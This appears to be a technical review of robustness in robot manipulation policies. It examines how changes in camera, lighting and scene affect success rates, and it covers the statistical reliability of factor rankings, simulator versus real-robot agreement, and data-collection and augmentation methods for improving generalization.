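Rankings of factors can usually separate those that do great harm from those that do little, but they rarely establish the order within either group. For example, the robot trials of Xie and colleagues show that new camera angles did more damage than new lighting, but not whether they did more damage than new table coverings. Every ranking also depends on how much the researchers changed each factor, and in one study an elevenfold drop in room light barely darkened the camera images. Researchers comparing simulators with real robots have mostly checked whether the same tasks succeed in both, but agreement on that is weak evidence that the same factors do the most harm in both.

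### Is a 10° turn a bigger change than a red lamp?

Researchers measure a camera's turn in degrees and a lamp's brightness in lux, but they have no standard unit for how much one tablecloth differs from another. A ranking therefore compares only the changes that a study made. If the researchers had turned the camera by 1° instead of 10°, the red lamp might have done more harm than the camera turn.

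THE COLOSSEUM reports that an object's size matters less than its colour, but it compared a wide choice of colours with mostly modest changes in size. Pumacay and colleagues drew colours from a set of 20, but set a separate size range for each task, partly so that their scripted demonstrator could still complete it. The hockey stick's size changed by at most 5% and the oven knob's by up to 50%.

Some studies have tried to put different changes on one scale. *RoboLab* added metres to radians, so a 10 cm shift counted as much as a 5.7° turn. In centimetres and degrees, it would have counted as much as a 10° turn. Cui and colleagues gave each hardware setting in LIBERO-RIG five levels of severity, but the third level of a camera twist need not be as severe as the third level of a change in table height.

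LIBERO-Plus's difficulty levels are useful for comparing policies, but using them to rank factors is circular, because each scene's level depends on how many of four reference policies solved it. A level-3 scene is one that two of the four solved, whether the camera or the lighting changed, so the two factors are equally hard at that level by definition. A new policy's scores at level 3 can show only whether its weaknesses differ from those of the reference policies. One factor may have more scenes at the hardest level than another, but that depends on how large the researchers made the changes.

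The benchmark probably also makes the milder factors look harder than they were in the original set, because Fei and colleagues removed the scenes that most of their policies had solved.

A common unit does exist for anyone who knows where the robot will work, namely the number of successes it will lose there. Let f(s) be how often a change of size s occurs in that workplace, and P_F(s) the success rate after such a change to factor F. The expected loss is

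L_F = Σ f(s) (P_T − P_F(s)),

where P_T is again the success rate in the training scenes. Suppose someone knocks the camera by 10° on 1% of days, which costs 40 points, and evening light costs 5 points on half of all days. The expected losses are 0.4 points for the camera and 2.5 for the light, so lighting matters more in that workplace even though the camera change is far more harmful when it happens.

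### How many trials would settle the order?

Xie and colleagues ran 12 trials for each new value of a factor, which gives the trial counts behind their percentages. Each policy had 12 trials in the unchanged scene, 156 with one change and 72 with two. For the six policies they tested, that makes 1,440 trials, which matches the published total.

A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved each result. For a success rate p in n trials, the Wilson interval is

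(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. The camera test had 11 successes in 24 trials, which gives (0.458 + 0.080 ± 0.215) / 1.160, or about 28% to 65%.

| Factor changed | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11/12 | 91.7% | 65–99% |
| Background | 32/36 | 88.9% | 75–96% |
| Lighting | 20/24 | 83.3% | 64–93% |
| Distractors | 29/36 | 80.6% | 65–90% |
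| Table texture | 19/36 | 52.8% | 37–68% |
| Camera orientation | 11/24 | 45.8% | 28–65% |

Two factors can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a better test is an interval for the difference. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a range for the success rate with new table textures from 18 percentage points below to 30 points above the rate with new camera angles. The trials therefore don't establish which change is harder. If every success rate is assumed equally likely beforehand, the results imply about a 70% chance that the camera change is harder. If the true rates matched those in the table, a study would need roughly 800 trials of each factor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

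The division into mild and severe factors is more secure. The success rate was 10 to 58 percentage points higher with new lighting than with new camera angles, and the intervals for the other five comparisons between a mild factor and a severe one also exclude zero. Two of those differences, between table texture and lighting and between table texture and distractors, would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for making six comparisons. But in the simulated trials in Factor World, table texture was also among the harder factors, and lighting and distractors were among the easier ones.

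These intervals cover only the variation between trials with the angles and papers that the team used. The team tested the robot at two new camera angles, so for a claim about new camera angles in general, the sample size is closer to two than to 24. More trials at those two angles would not show how the robot performs at a third, and the effect can differ greatly between angles. The two camera tilts that Li and colleagues simulated had very different effects on the same picking task.

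Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured the variation between trials when he accidentally ran the same test twice, ten minutes apart. Diffusion Policy succeeded from seven of the ten fixed starting positions of a ball in both runs, but the outcome was the same at only six positions, close to the 5.8 expected from two unrelated runs with seven successes each. He also calculated that ten trials in each condition would detect a fall in success rate from 70% to 40% only about 12% of the time.

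Simulators make it practical to run more trials, but the order of factors with similar effects can still be uncertain. In THE COLOSSEUM, PerAct's success rates with distractors and with new lighting differed by two percentage points, over about 500 attempts each. That difference is within the margin of error of about four points. RVT's results are clearer, since it did far worse with distractors than with new lighting.

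More trials also cannot remove the differences between training runs. Two policies trained on the same demonstrations can differ because each run starts from different random values and takes the examples in a different order. If σ is the standard deviation of the true success rate across training runs, the variance of a measured success rate is

σ² + p(1 − p)/n.

Running more trials shrinks only the second term. If σ is 5 points and the policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard deviation of 5.5 points after 500 trials and still 5 points after a million.

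Some of this variation cancels when a study ranks factors for a single policy, because a good training run raises the scores for every factor. But a run can also change the ranking if it happens to rely on a cue that another ignores, as in one of Gerigk and colleagues' three training runs of π0.5. Xie and colleagues averaged over several training runs in simulation. Pumacay and colleagues trained each policy once, as did Morgan and colleagues later in *Colosseum V2*.

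### Did the lighting change reach the policy?

Cowling's main experiment shows that researchers can change a room's lighting without changing the policy's input much. He trained ACT, SmolVLA, Diffusion Policy and π0.5 on the same 50 demonstrations on an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red balls. Each policy had ten trials in ordinary room light and ten with the lamps off and the windows screened, for a total of 80 trials.

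| | Training | Ordinary light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the workspace | About 500 lux | 519 lux | 45 lux |
| Brightness of front camera image (0–255) | 157.7 | 161.3 | 155.9 |
| Brightness of wrist camera image (0–255) | 163.3 | 161.6 | 130.4 |
| Colour saturation of front camera image | 0.110 | 0.162 | 0.103 |
| Successes | – | 20/40 | 19/40 |

The room became 11.5 times darker, but the front camera's images became only 3% darker and the wrist camera's 19%. Brightness values in an image file are not proportional to light, so Cowling converted them by raising them to the power 2.2. After this conversion, the front camera recorded about 7% less light ((155.9/161.3)^2.2 ≈ 0.93) and the wrist camera about 38% less. With fixed settings, both would have recorded about 90% less.

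Both cameras were set to automatic exposure, which compensates for a darker room, for example by collecting light for longer. Cowling considers this the most likely explanation, but he read the settings only after the experiment and did not repeat it with the exposure locked. He also ran the two conditions on different days and scored the trials himself, knowing which condition he was watching.

The success rate fell by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from a 23-point fall to a 19-point rise. A fall of 20 points or more is therefore unlikely, but a fall of 10 points remains possible. The result is evidence that these robots, with their cameras, can work in a dim room. The policies received hardly any dark images, so the result doesn't show whether they can handle such images.

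Even the ordinary condition differed from the training conditions. Its light level matched the demonstrations, but its front-camera images were 47% more saturated, a difference that measuring the light level alone would have missed. The low-light images had nearly the same colours as the training images.

Cowling suggests that automatic camera adjustment may partly explain why lighting changes seem mild in real-robot tests and harmful in some simulators, which alter the image directly. This explanation could apply to the test by Shang and colleagues, who dimmed a room from about 300 to 27 lux. It fits the 2023 robot trials by Xie and colleagues less well, because their coloured lamps cast new shadows, and a camera that adjusts the whole image at once cannot remove a shadow from one part of it.

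A test of whether a robot will work in the evening should include automatic exposure, because the robot will have it when in use. Cowling recommends locking the exposure at its training setting when comparing how well policies handle dark images. In both cases, he advises researchers to report the camera settings and compare the test images with the training images.

The same check is useful for other factors. In PerAct and RVT, for example, the 3D reconstruction removes most of the effect of a camera movement before the input reaches the network.

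### Do simulators and real robots agree?

Pumacay and colleagues compared a PerAct policy trained and tested in simulation with one trained and tested on a real arm, using the same four tasks. They report an R² of 0.614, which means that a straight line fitted to the two sets of results accounts for about 61% of the variation in either set.

The agreement was weakest for the target's colour, table texture and camera pose, with R² between 0.46 and 0.52. For seven other factors, R² was between 0.74 and 0.94, with table colour the highest. Camera pose is also the factor on which the published rankings disagree most.

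But R² does not measure whether simulation ranks the factors correctly. Each data point is one run of one task, so a high R² for lighting means that the tasks that went well under new lighting in simulation also went well on the robot. Suppose four tasks succeed 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time in simulation, both with new lighting and with a moved camera. On the robot, the success rates are the same with new lighting but drop to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% with the moved camera. R² is 1 for both factors, even though the two changes are equally harmful in simulation and, on the robot, the policy succeeds half as often with the moved camera as with new lighting.

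Success rates in simulation and on the robot can have similar averages without being strongly correlated. For table textures, the averages differed by less than 5%, but R² was only moderate.

Pumacay and colleagues also tested whether staged changes resemble ordinary clutter. They had the real arm slide a block to a target under three combinations of changes, then in three realistic scenes, with five runs of ten attempts for each. The correlations they report, 0.75, 0.01 and 0.83, are squared values, and the underlying correlations in the first and third cases are negative, at −0.87 and −0.91. In those cases, runs with more successes under the staged changes tended to be paired with runs with fewer in the realistic scene. Since nothing links the first run in one setting to the first run in another, the correlations mean little, whether positive or negative.

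The averages are more informative:

| Staged changes | Success with staged changes | Success in the realistic scene |
|---|---|---|
| Distractors and object size | 24% | 12% |
| Lighting, table texture, distractors and object size | 36% | 20% |
| Distractors and lighting | 64% | 46% |

The three scenes rank in the same order in both columns, but success was 12 to 18 points lower in the realistic versions. The staged changes therefore made an actual workbench or dining table look easier than it was.

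Morgan and colleagues' comparison of simulation and hardware comes closer to testing a ranking of factors. They trained ACT on five real tasks and ran 20 trials of each task in seven conditions, including the unchanged scene. Across the 35 combinations of task and condition, R² between simulated and real success rates was 0.49. When they divided each success rate by the rate in the unchanged scene, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 percentage points on average.

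A simulator with that typical error could identify a change that halves a robot's success rate. It could not reliably order factors such as background, lighting and distractors, which lay within about 8 points of each other in the 2023 robot trials. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points after 20 attempts, so some of the disagreement must come from the small number of robot trials, and even a perfect simulator would not have reached an R² of 1. The hardware tests also left out camera pose, so they can't be used to check the simulator on that factor.

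Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) report closer agreement in *ROBOSNAP*, but for tasks instead of factors. Their system builds a simulated copy of a real scene from one photograph. Across ten tasks in unchanged scenes, π0.5's success rates in the copies and on the real arm had a correlation of 0.887 (R² = 0.79). With only ten tasks, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.58 to 0.97.

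Zhang and colleagues tested six scene changes only on the real arm, so their results do not show whether the simulated copies would rank the factors correctly. Their real-robot ranking is still based on more trials than most. The table shows results for π0.5 after training on 30 real demonstrations per task, with 300 trials per condition.

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Cubes and fruit added to the table | 29.0% |
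| Room light switched off | 26.3% |
| Tablecloth added | 25.7% |
| Object moved by about 10 cm | 16.7% |
| Camera moved to another viewpoint | 13.3% |
| Arm started from another position | 5.7% |

The first three changes lowered success by 4 to 7 points, which chance could nearly explain, and their order is not established. The last three clearly did more harm. Among them, the new starting position was clearly worse than the moved camera, but the moved camera and the moved object were too close to rank. But each factor had only one new value, so the 300 trials give a fairly precise result only for those values, such as one tablecloth and one new viewpoint.

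This ranking can still serve as a rough check on LIBERO-Plus. There, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, did worst with new starting poses, followed by moved cameras, new layouts, new backgrounds and new lighting. The order is the same on the real arm if the moved object counts as a new layout and the tablecloth as a new background. The match is partly luck, since the results for backgrounds and lighting differ by about one point in both studies and other policies in LIBERO-Plus had different orders. But in both the simulator and the real trials, new starting poses and moved cameras did much more harm than new backgrounds and lighting.

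## Does training on more varied scenes remove the failures?

Training on more varied scenes removes many of the failures caused by changes to the image, but few of those caused by changes that require a new movement. When Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. More scenes also do little to stop a policy from relying on a misleading cue if each task keeps its own set of scenes.

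### Spreading the same demonstrations over more scenes

In Factor World, Xie and colleagues increased the number of training environments from 5 to 100 but kept the total number of demonstrations the same. In the block-to-goal task, for example, a policy learned from either 400 demonstrations in each of 5 environments or 20 in each of 100. The increase cut the largest generalization gap for any factor from about 40 percentage points to less than 10.

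As the training environments became more varied, some policies succeeded slightly less often in them, which by itself narrows the gap in success between the training environments and the altered scenes. But success in the altered scenes also rose, so the policies did become more robust.

Image augmentation adds variety without new demonstrations. Random cropping shifts each training image slightly but leaves the demonstrator's action unchanged. On the real robot, cropping helped most with new camera angles and, to the researchers' surprise, with new table textures. Perhaps cropping weakens any fixed link between pixel positions and arm movements, so the policy relies more on where the gripper is relative to the can. Random changes in brightness and colour also helped with new table textures.

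Xie and colleagues and Li and colleagues label the same robot policies differently, and Li and colleagues' labels seem more likely to be correct. According to Li and colleagues, new table textures lowered performance by 38.9 points for the policy trained without augmentation and by 16.7 points for the policy trained with it. If the labels were reversed, augmentation would have more than doubled the loss, which is hard to reconcile with the benefits that Xie and colleagues describe.

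Pretrained image features helped less. Policies built on R3M or on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, did well in Factor World's training environments but much worse in new ones. CLIP's features outperformed a network trained from scratch mainly when the objects had new textures.

Robot demonstrations of other tasks were more useful. One policy was trained only on the real robot's demonstrations from the test setting, which were about a third of the total. It did about as well in the usual scene as a policy trained on everything, but much worse after scene changes.

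The full dataset was also almost three times as large as the first policy's, so Xie and colleagues trained a third policy on a random sample of it with the same number of demonstrations as the first. Only about a third of that sample came from the test setting. The third policy matched the first under most scene changes, so varied recordings from elsewhere made up for the missing ones from the test setting. The exception was new distractors, where the first policy succeeded in 75.0% of trials and the third in 44.4%. Recordings of other tasks, such as opening a fridge, may be a poor substitute for practice at picking a named object out of clutter.

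### New images, old movements

Fei and colleagues made their training set by replaying the recorded actions from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded. They then used this set to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had learned all four groups of LIBERO tasks together.

| Factor | Varied in the new training set? | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
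| Camera | Yes | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Sensor noise | Yes | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | Added objects only | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Starting pose | No | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Language | Yes | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | Yes | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7% | 94.9% |

Replaying old actions explains much of this pattern. The can stays in place when the camera moves, so the old movement still works and the policy can learn to connect it with the new view. The old movement misses if the can moves or the arm starts elsewhere, and Fei and colleagues left out both changes because they could not generate reliable demonstrations for them. RageVLA's method of shifting the gripper's path along with the object is one way to supply the missing movements.

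The 8.6-point gain with new starting poses is therefore a little surprising. It may come from the extra training, since the comparison includes no version trained for longer on the original demonstrations. Even with the gain, the policy only roughly matches the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT policies, which were trained separately on each group of tasks and reached 31.9%.

### How new were the test scenes?

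The training and test scenes in LIBERO-Plus come from the same generator. Fei and colleagues used different textures, distractors and noise settings for training, but their training cameras were only 5° away from the test cameras on the sphere around the scene. A 5° swing shifts the apparent position of an object 20 cm from the centre of the workspace by 1.7 cm, whereas a 45° swing from the usual view shifts it by 15 cm. The retrained policy therefore had to generalise across a much smaller camera change than the original policy did.

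Factor World has the same limitation. Xie and colleagues drew the training and test camera positions from the same small box, so the gap of less than 10 points applies to new positions inside that box.

On LIBERO-RIG, a more independent test, the retrained policy kept its advantage when the camera moved but not when commands were rotated, a fault absent from the training images. A stricter test would leave a whole family of changes out of training, for example by training with coloured lamps and testing with hard shadows.

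Even training on the same kinds of scene changes used in the test may not restore the original success rate. After training on demonstrations with all of THE COLOSSEUM's changes, PerAct regained only three quarters of the success rate it had lost in the test that combined them.

Pumacay and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to harder tasks, but thin coverage in the training data could also explain it. The retrained policy still had only 100 demonstrations per task to cover 20 colours, 213 textures, 78 distractors and many object sizes and camera poses. Training on 1,000 or more demonstrations would help distinguish between the two explanations.

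### Which factor should the next demonstrations vary?

On a real robot, someone has to move the lamps or the camera and then guide the arm through the task again. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate which factor is most worth that effort. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a starting set of demonstrations, each with at most one factor changed.
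2. Remove all the demonstrations that vary one factor, such as camera pose, and train a policy on the rest.
3. Put the removed demonstrations back in a few steps, and train a new policy at each step.
4. Measure every policy's success in the conditions where the robot will work.
5. Fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the benefit of further demonstrations.
6. Repeat this for the other factors, and collect more demonstrations of the one with the largest predicted gain.

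If n is the number of demonstrations that vary the factor and m is the number of all the others, the predicted success rate is

Φ(n) = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ,

where a is positive and b is negative. Suppose a team has 80 demonstrations, 20 of which vary the camera. The policy succeeds 50% of the time without those 20 and 60% with them. The curve through these two points predicts 66% after 20 more camera demonstrations. If removing the 20 lighting demonstrations had lowered success only to 58%, the curve would predict about 61.5% after 20 more of those. The next demonstrations should then vary the camera.

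The formula assumes that enough demonstrations of any one factor would eventually raise success to 100%, even if other factors still cause failures. It can therefore only be reasonable for modest additions, and Zha and colleagues warn that its predictions are less precise for large ones.

They compared this method with simpler ones on five simulated tasks, using Diffusion Policy. To save computation, they drew each curve for a pair of factors and split the new demonstrations evenly between the two factors in the best pair. Re-Mix is an existing method that weights the different parts of a training set.

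| How the team chose what to collect | Success after 20 more demonstrations | Success after 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted gain | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal numbers for every factor | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Re-Mix weights | 45.0% | 47.2% |

The second row is the strategy of choosing factors by how much harm they do. It did worse than following the curves, because extra demonstrations can help little even when a factor is very harmful. Focusing on the most harmful factor is a sensible first guess, but not necessarily the best use of a limited budget.

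The size of the advantage is uncertain. In one task, the policy guided by Re-Mix succeeded 61.9% of the time after 20 additional demonstrations but only 28.7% after 100. Each policy had about 4,000 trials, so chance in the trials cannot explain the drop. Either the extra demonstrations made the policy worse or results varied greatly between training runs. If results varied that much, the other averages are less reliable too.

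On a real arm, following the curves beat the other strategies by up to 26 points, or about four of the roughly 15 trials per policy. In all three tasks with π0, Zha and colleagues found that new demonstrations helped most when they varied visual factors, such as table texture and lighting. Varying object positions or starting poses added little, apparently because the initial demonstrations already covered those well. This is compatible with the LIBERO result, where new starting poses ruined π0's performance, because π0 had trained on much less varied layouts there.

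Estimating the curves also takes many trials. In simulation, five visual factors required 12 trained policies, which at 15 trials each would mean 180 trials on a real robot. To avoid these trials, Zha and colleagues instead measured how similar the policy's internal features were for the first images from the target scenes and the closest training images. Over three simulated tasks with 100 more demonstrations, curves based on this similarity averaged 66.9%, compared with 68.6% for curves based on success rates.

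However, similar features do not guarantee the right behaviour. A scene with a can, filmed from the camera usually used for the bottle, may closely resemble a training scene but still lead the policy to pick up the bottle.

#### Can a policy combine separate changes?

Changing one factor at a time also requires fewer scenes. With four factors and five values of each, 17 scenes are enough to include every value, while covering every combination would take 625. Zha and colleagues adopted this strategy from Gao and colleagues, who call it the L-shape because, for two factors, the scenes form one row and one column of a grid.

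The strategy relies on the policy to combine what it learned from separate changes. The real-robot tests required some of this, because they changed several factors together. But every demonstration changed only one factor, so the experiments cannot show whether the same number of demonstrations with several changes each would have worked better.

### When more scenes leave the cue intact

Varied demonstrations can help by covering the conditions in which the robot will work and by stopping a cue from predicting the task. A dataset may do only one of these.

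Suppose a robot learns to pick up a can or a bottle, and both objects are always on the counter. The table compares four sets of demonstrations. Within each set, every listed pairing of object and view is equally common. The third column gives the mutual information I between task and view, which is 1 bit when the view always identifies the task.

| Demonstrations | Number of views | Information about the task | Normalized measure |
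|---|---|---|---|
| Can from one left view, bottle from one right view | 2 | 1 bit | 1.00 |
| Can from ten left views, bottle from ten right views | 20 | 1 bit | 0.38 |
| Can from both views, bottle from the left only | 2 | 0.25 bits | 0.27 |
| Can and bottle from both views | 2 | 0 bits | 0 |

The second set has ten times as many views as the first, and a policy trained on it should cope better if the left camera moves a little. But the left views still always go with the can, so the policy could still ignore the instruction. The third set, an L-shape, leaves a weak cue because the right view always goes with the can. The fourth set removes the cue with only two views, though a policy trained on it may fail when the camera moves to a third position.

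The last column uses a measure from Xing and colleagues, who divide the mutual information by the average entropy of the task T and the view V:

Ī = 2I(T; V) / (H(T) + H(V)).

Entropy H is higher when a variable takes many values equally often. Adding views raises H(V), which lowers the measure from 1 to 0.38 in the second set even though the view still identifies the task perfectly. A lower value therefore doesn't show that the view has stopped identifying the task.

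More views on each side could still weaken the shortcut, since a rule linking ten views to the can may be harder to learn than a rule linking one. Xing and colleagues found fewer shortcuts after training on more varied demonstrations. They also recommend including some of the same views in different parts of a dataset, which makes the view a less reliable cue.

Adding another laboratory's recordings to a large robot dataset brings new scenes, but usually also new tasks that appear only in those scenes. Xing and colleagues compared image features from the start of each recording in 27 collections from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of recordings from many laboratories, and found that the collections formed separate clusters with little overlap.

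### Repainting old demonstrations

Software can create some of the missing pairings without a new demonstration. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) edit the first frame of a recording, for example by changing the background, and use a video model to repaint the remaining frames to match. The model follows the outlines in the original video from every camera, so the recorded actions should still fit. The same movement then appears with many backgrounds, so the background becomes a less useful cue.

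Too much synthetic video could outweigh the real recordings or introduce errors. Tong and colleagues choose the mix of real and synthetic video before training. They extract features from all the images and find the direction along which the features vary most. They then divide the features' average position along that direction by the standard deviation of those positions, and look for a mix with a high ratio.

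One test compared recorded movements with those π0 predicted when trained on each of six data mixes, without running the robot. The robustness score rewards low error in altered scenes and penalizes higher error in familiar ones.

| Synthetic recordings per real one | Feature ratio | Error in altered scenes | Error in familiar scenes | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.142 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 | 0 |
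| 1 | 0.217 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 41.5 |

Adding one synthetic recording per real one nearly eliminated the error in altered scenes, but raised the error in familiar scenes by about 70%. The policy did much worse at three synthetic recordings per real one, where the feature ratio was also lowest. Tong and colleagues attribute this setback to real and synthetic features cancelling each other out, but a single poor training run could also explain both the setback and the recovery at four to one. Across all six mixes, the correlation between the feature ratio and the robustness score is only about 0.14, so the ratio is weak evidence for choosing a mix.

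The robot trials show a large benefit from the repainted recordings. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Policy and task | Training recordings | Familiar scene | New lighting | Distractors | New background | New table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pick up a toy | Real only | 40% | 35% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| π0, pick up a toy | Mixed | 70% | 70% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| π0, fold clothes | Real only | 60% | 50% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
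| π0, fold clothes | Mixed | 80% | 80% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Diffusion Policy, pick up a toy | Real only | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy, pick up a toy | Mixed | 70% | 75% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The gains with new backgrounds and table textures are far too large to be chance. But the robot trials compared the carefully chosen mix only with real recordings, so they don't show whether any reasonable amount of repainted video would have worked as well.

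Tong and colleagues attribute the improvement to less shortcut learning. Success with a new background can't show this, because training on similar backgrounds would also improve the policy. They would need a crossed test, like the one in which DILL reduced shortcuts.

Repainting can put the toy on a hundred different tables, but the arm makes the same movement on all of them, as it does when replaying old actions in new scenes. Handling a new camera position or a new toy position requires other methods, such as giving the policy the camera's pose as an input or recording new movements.
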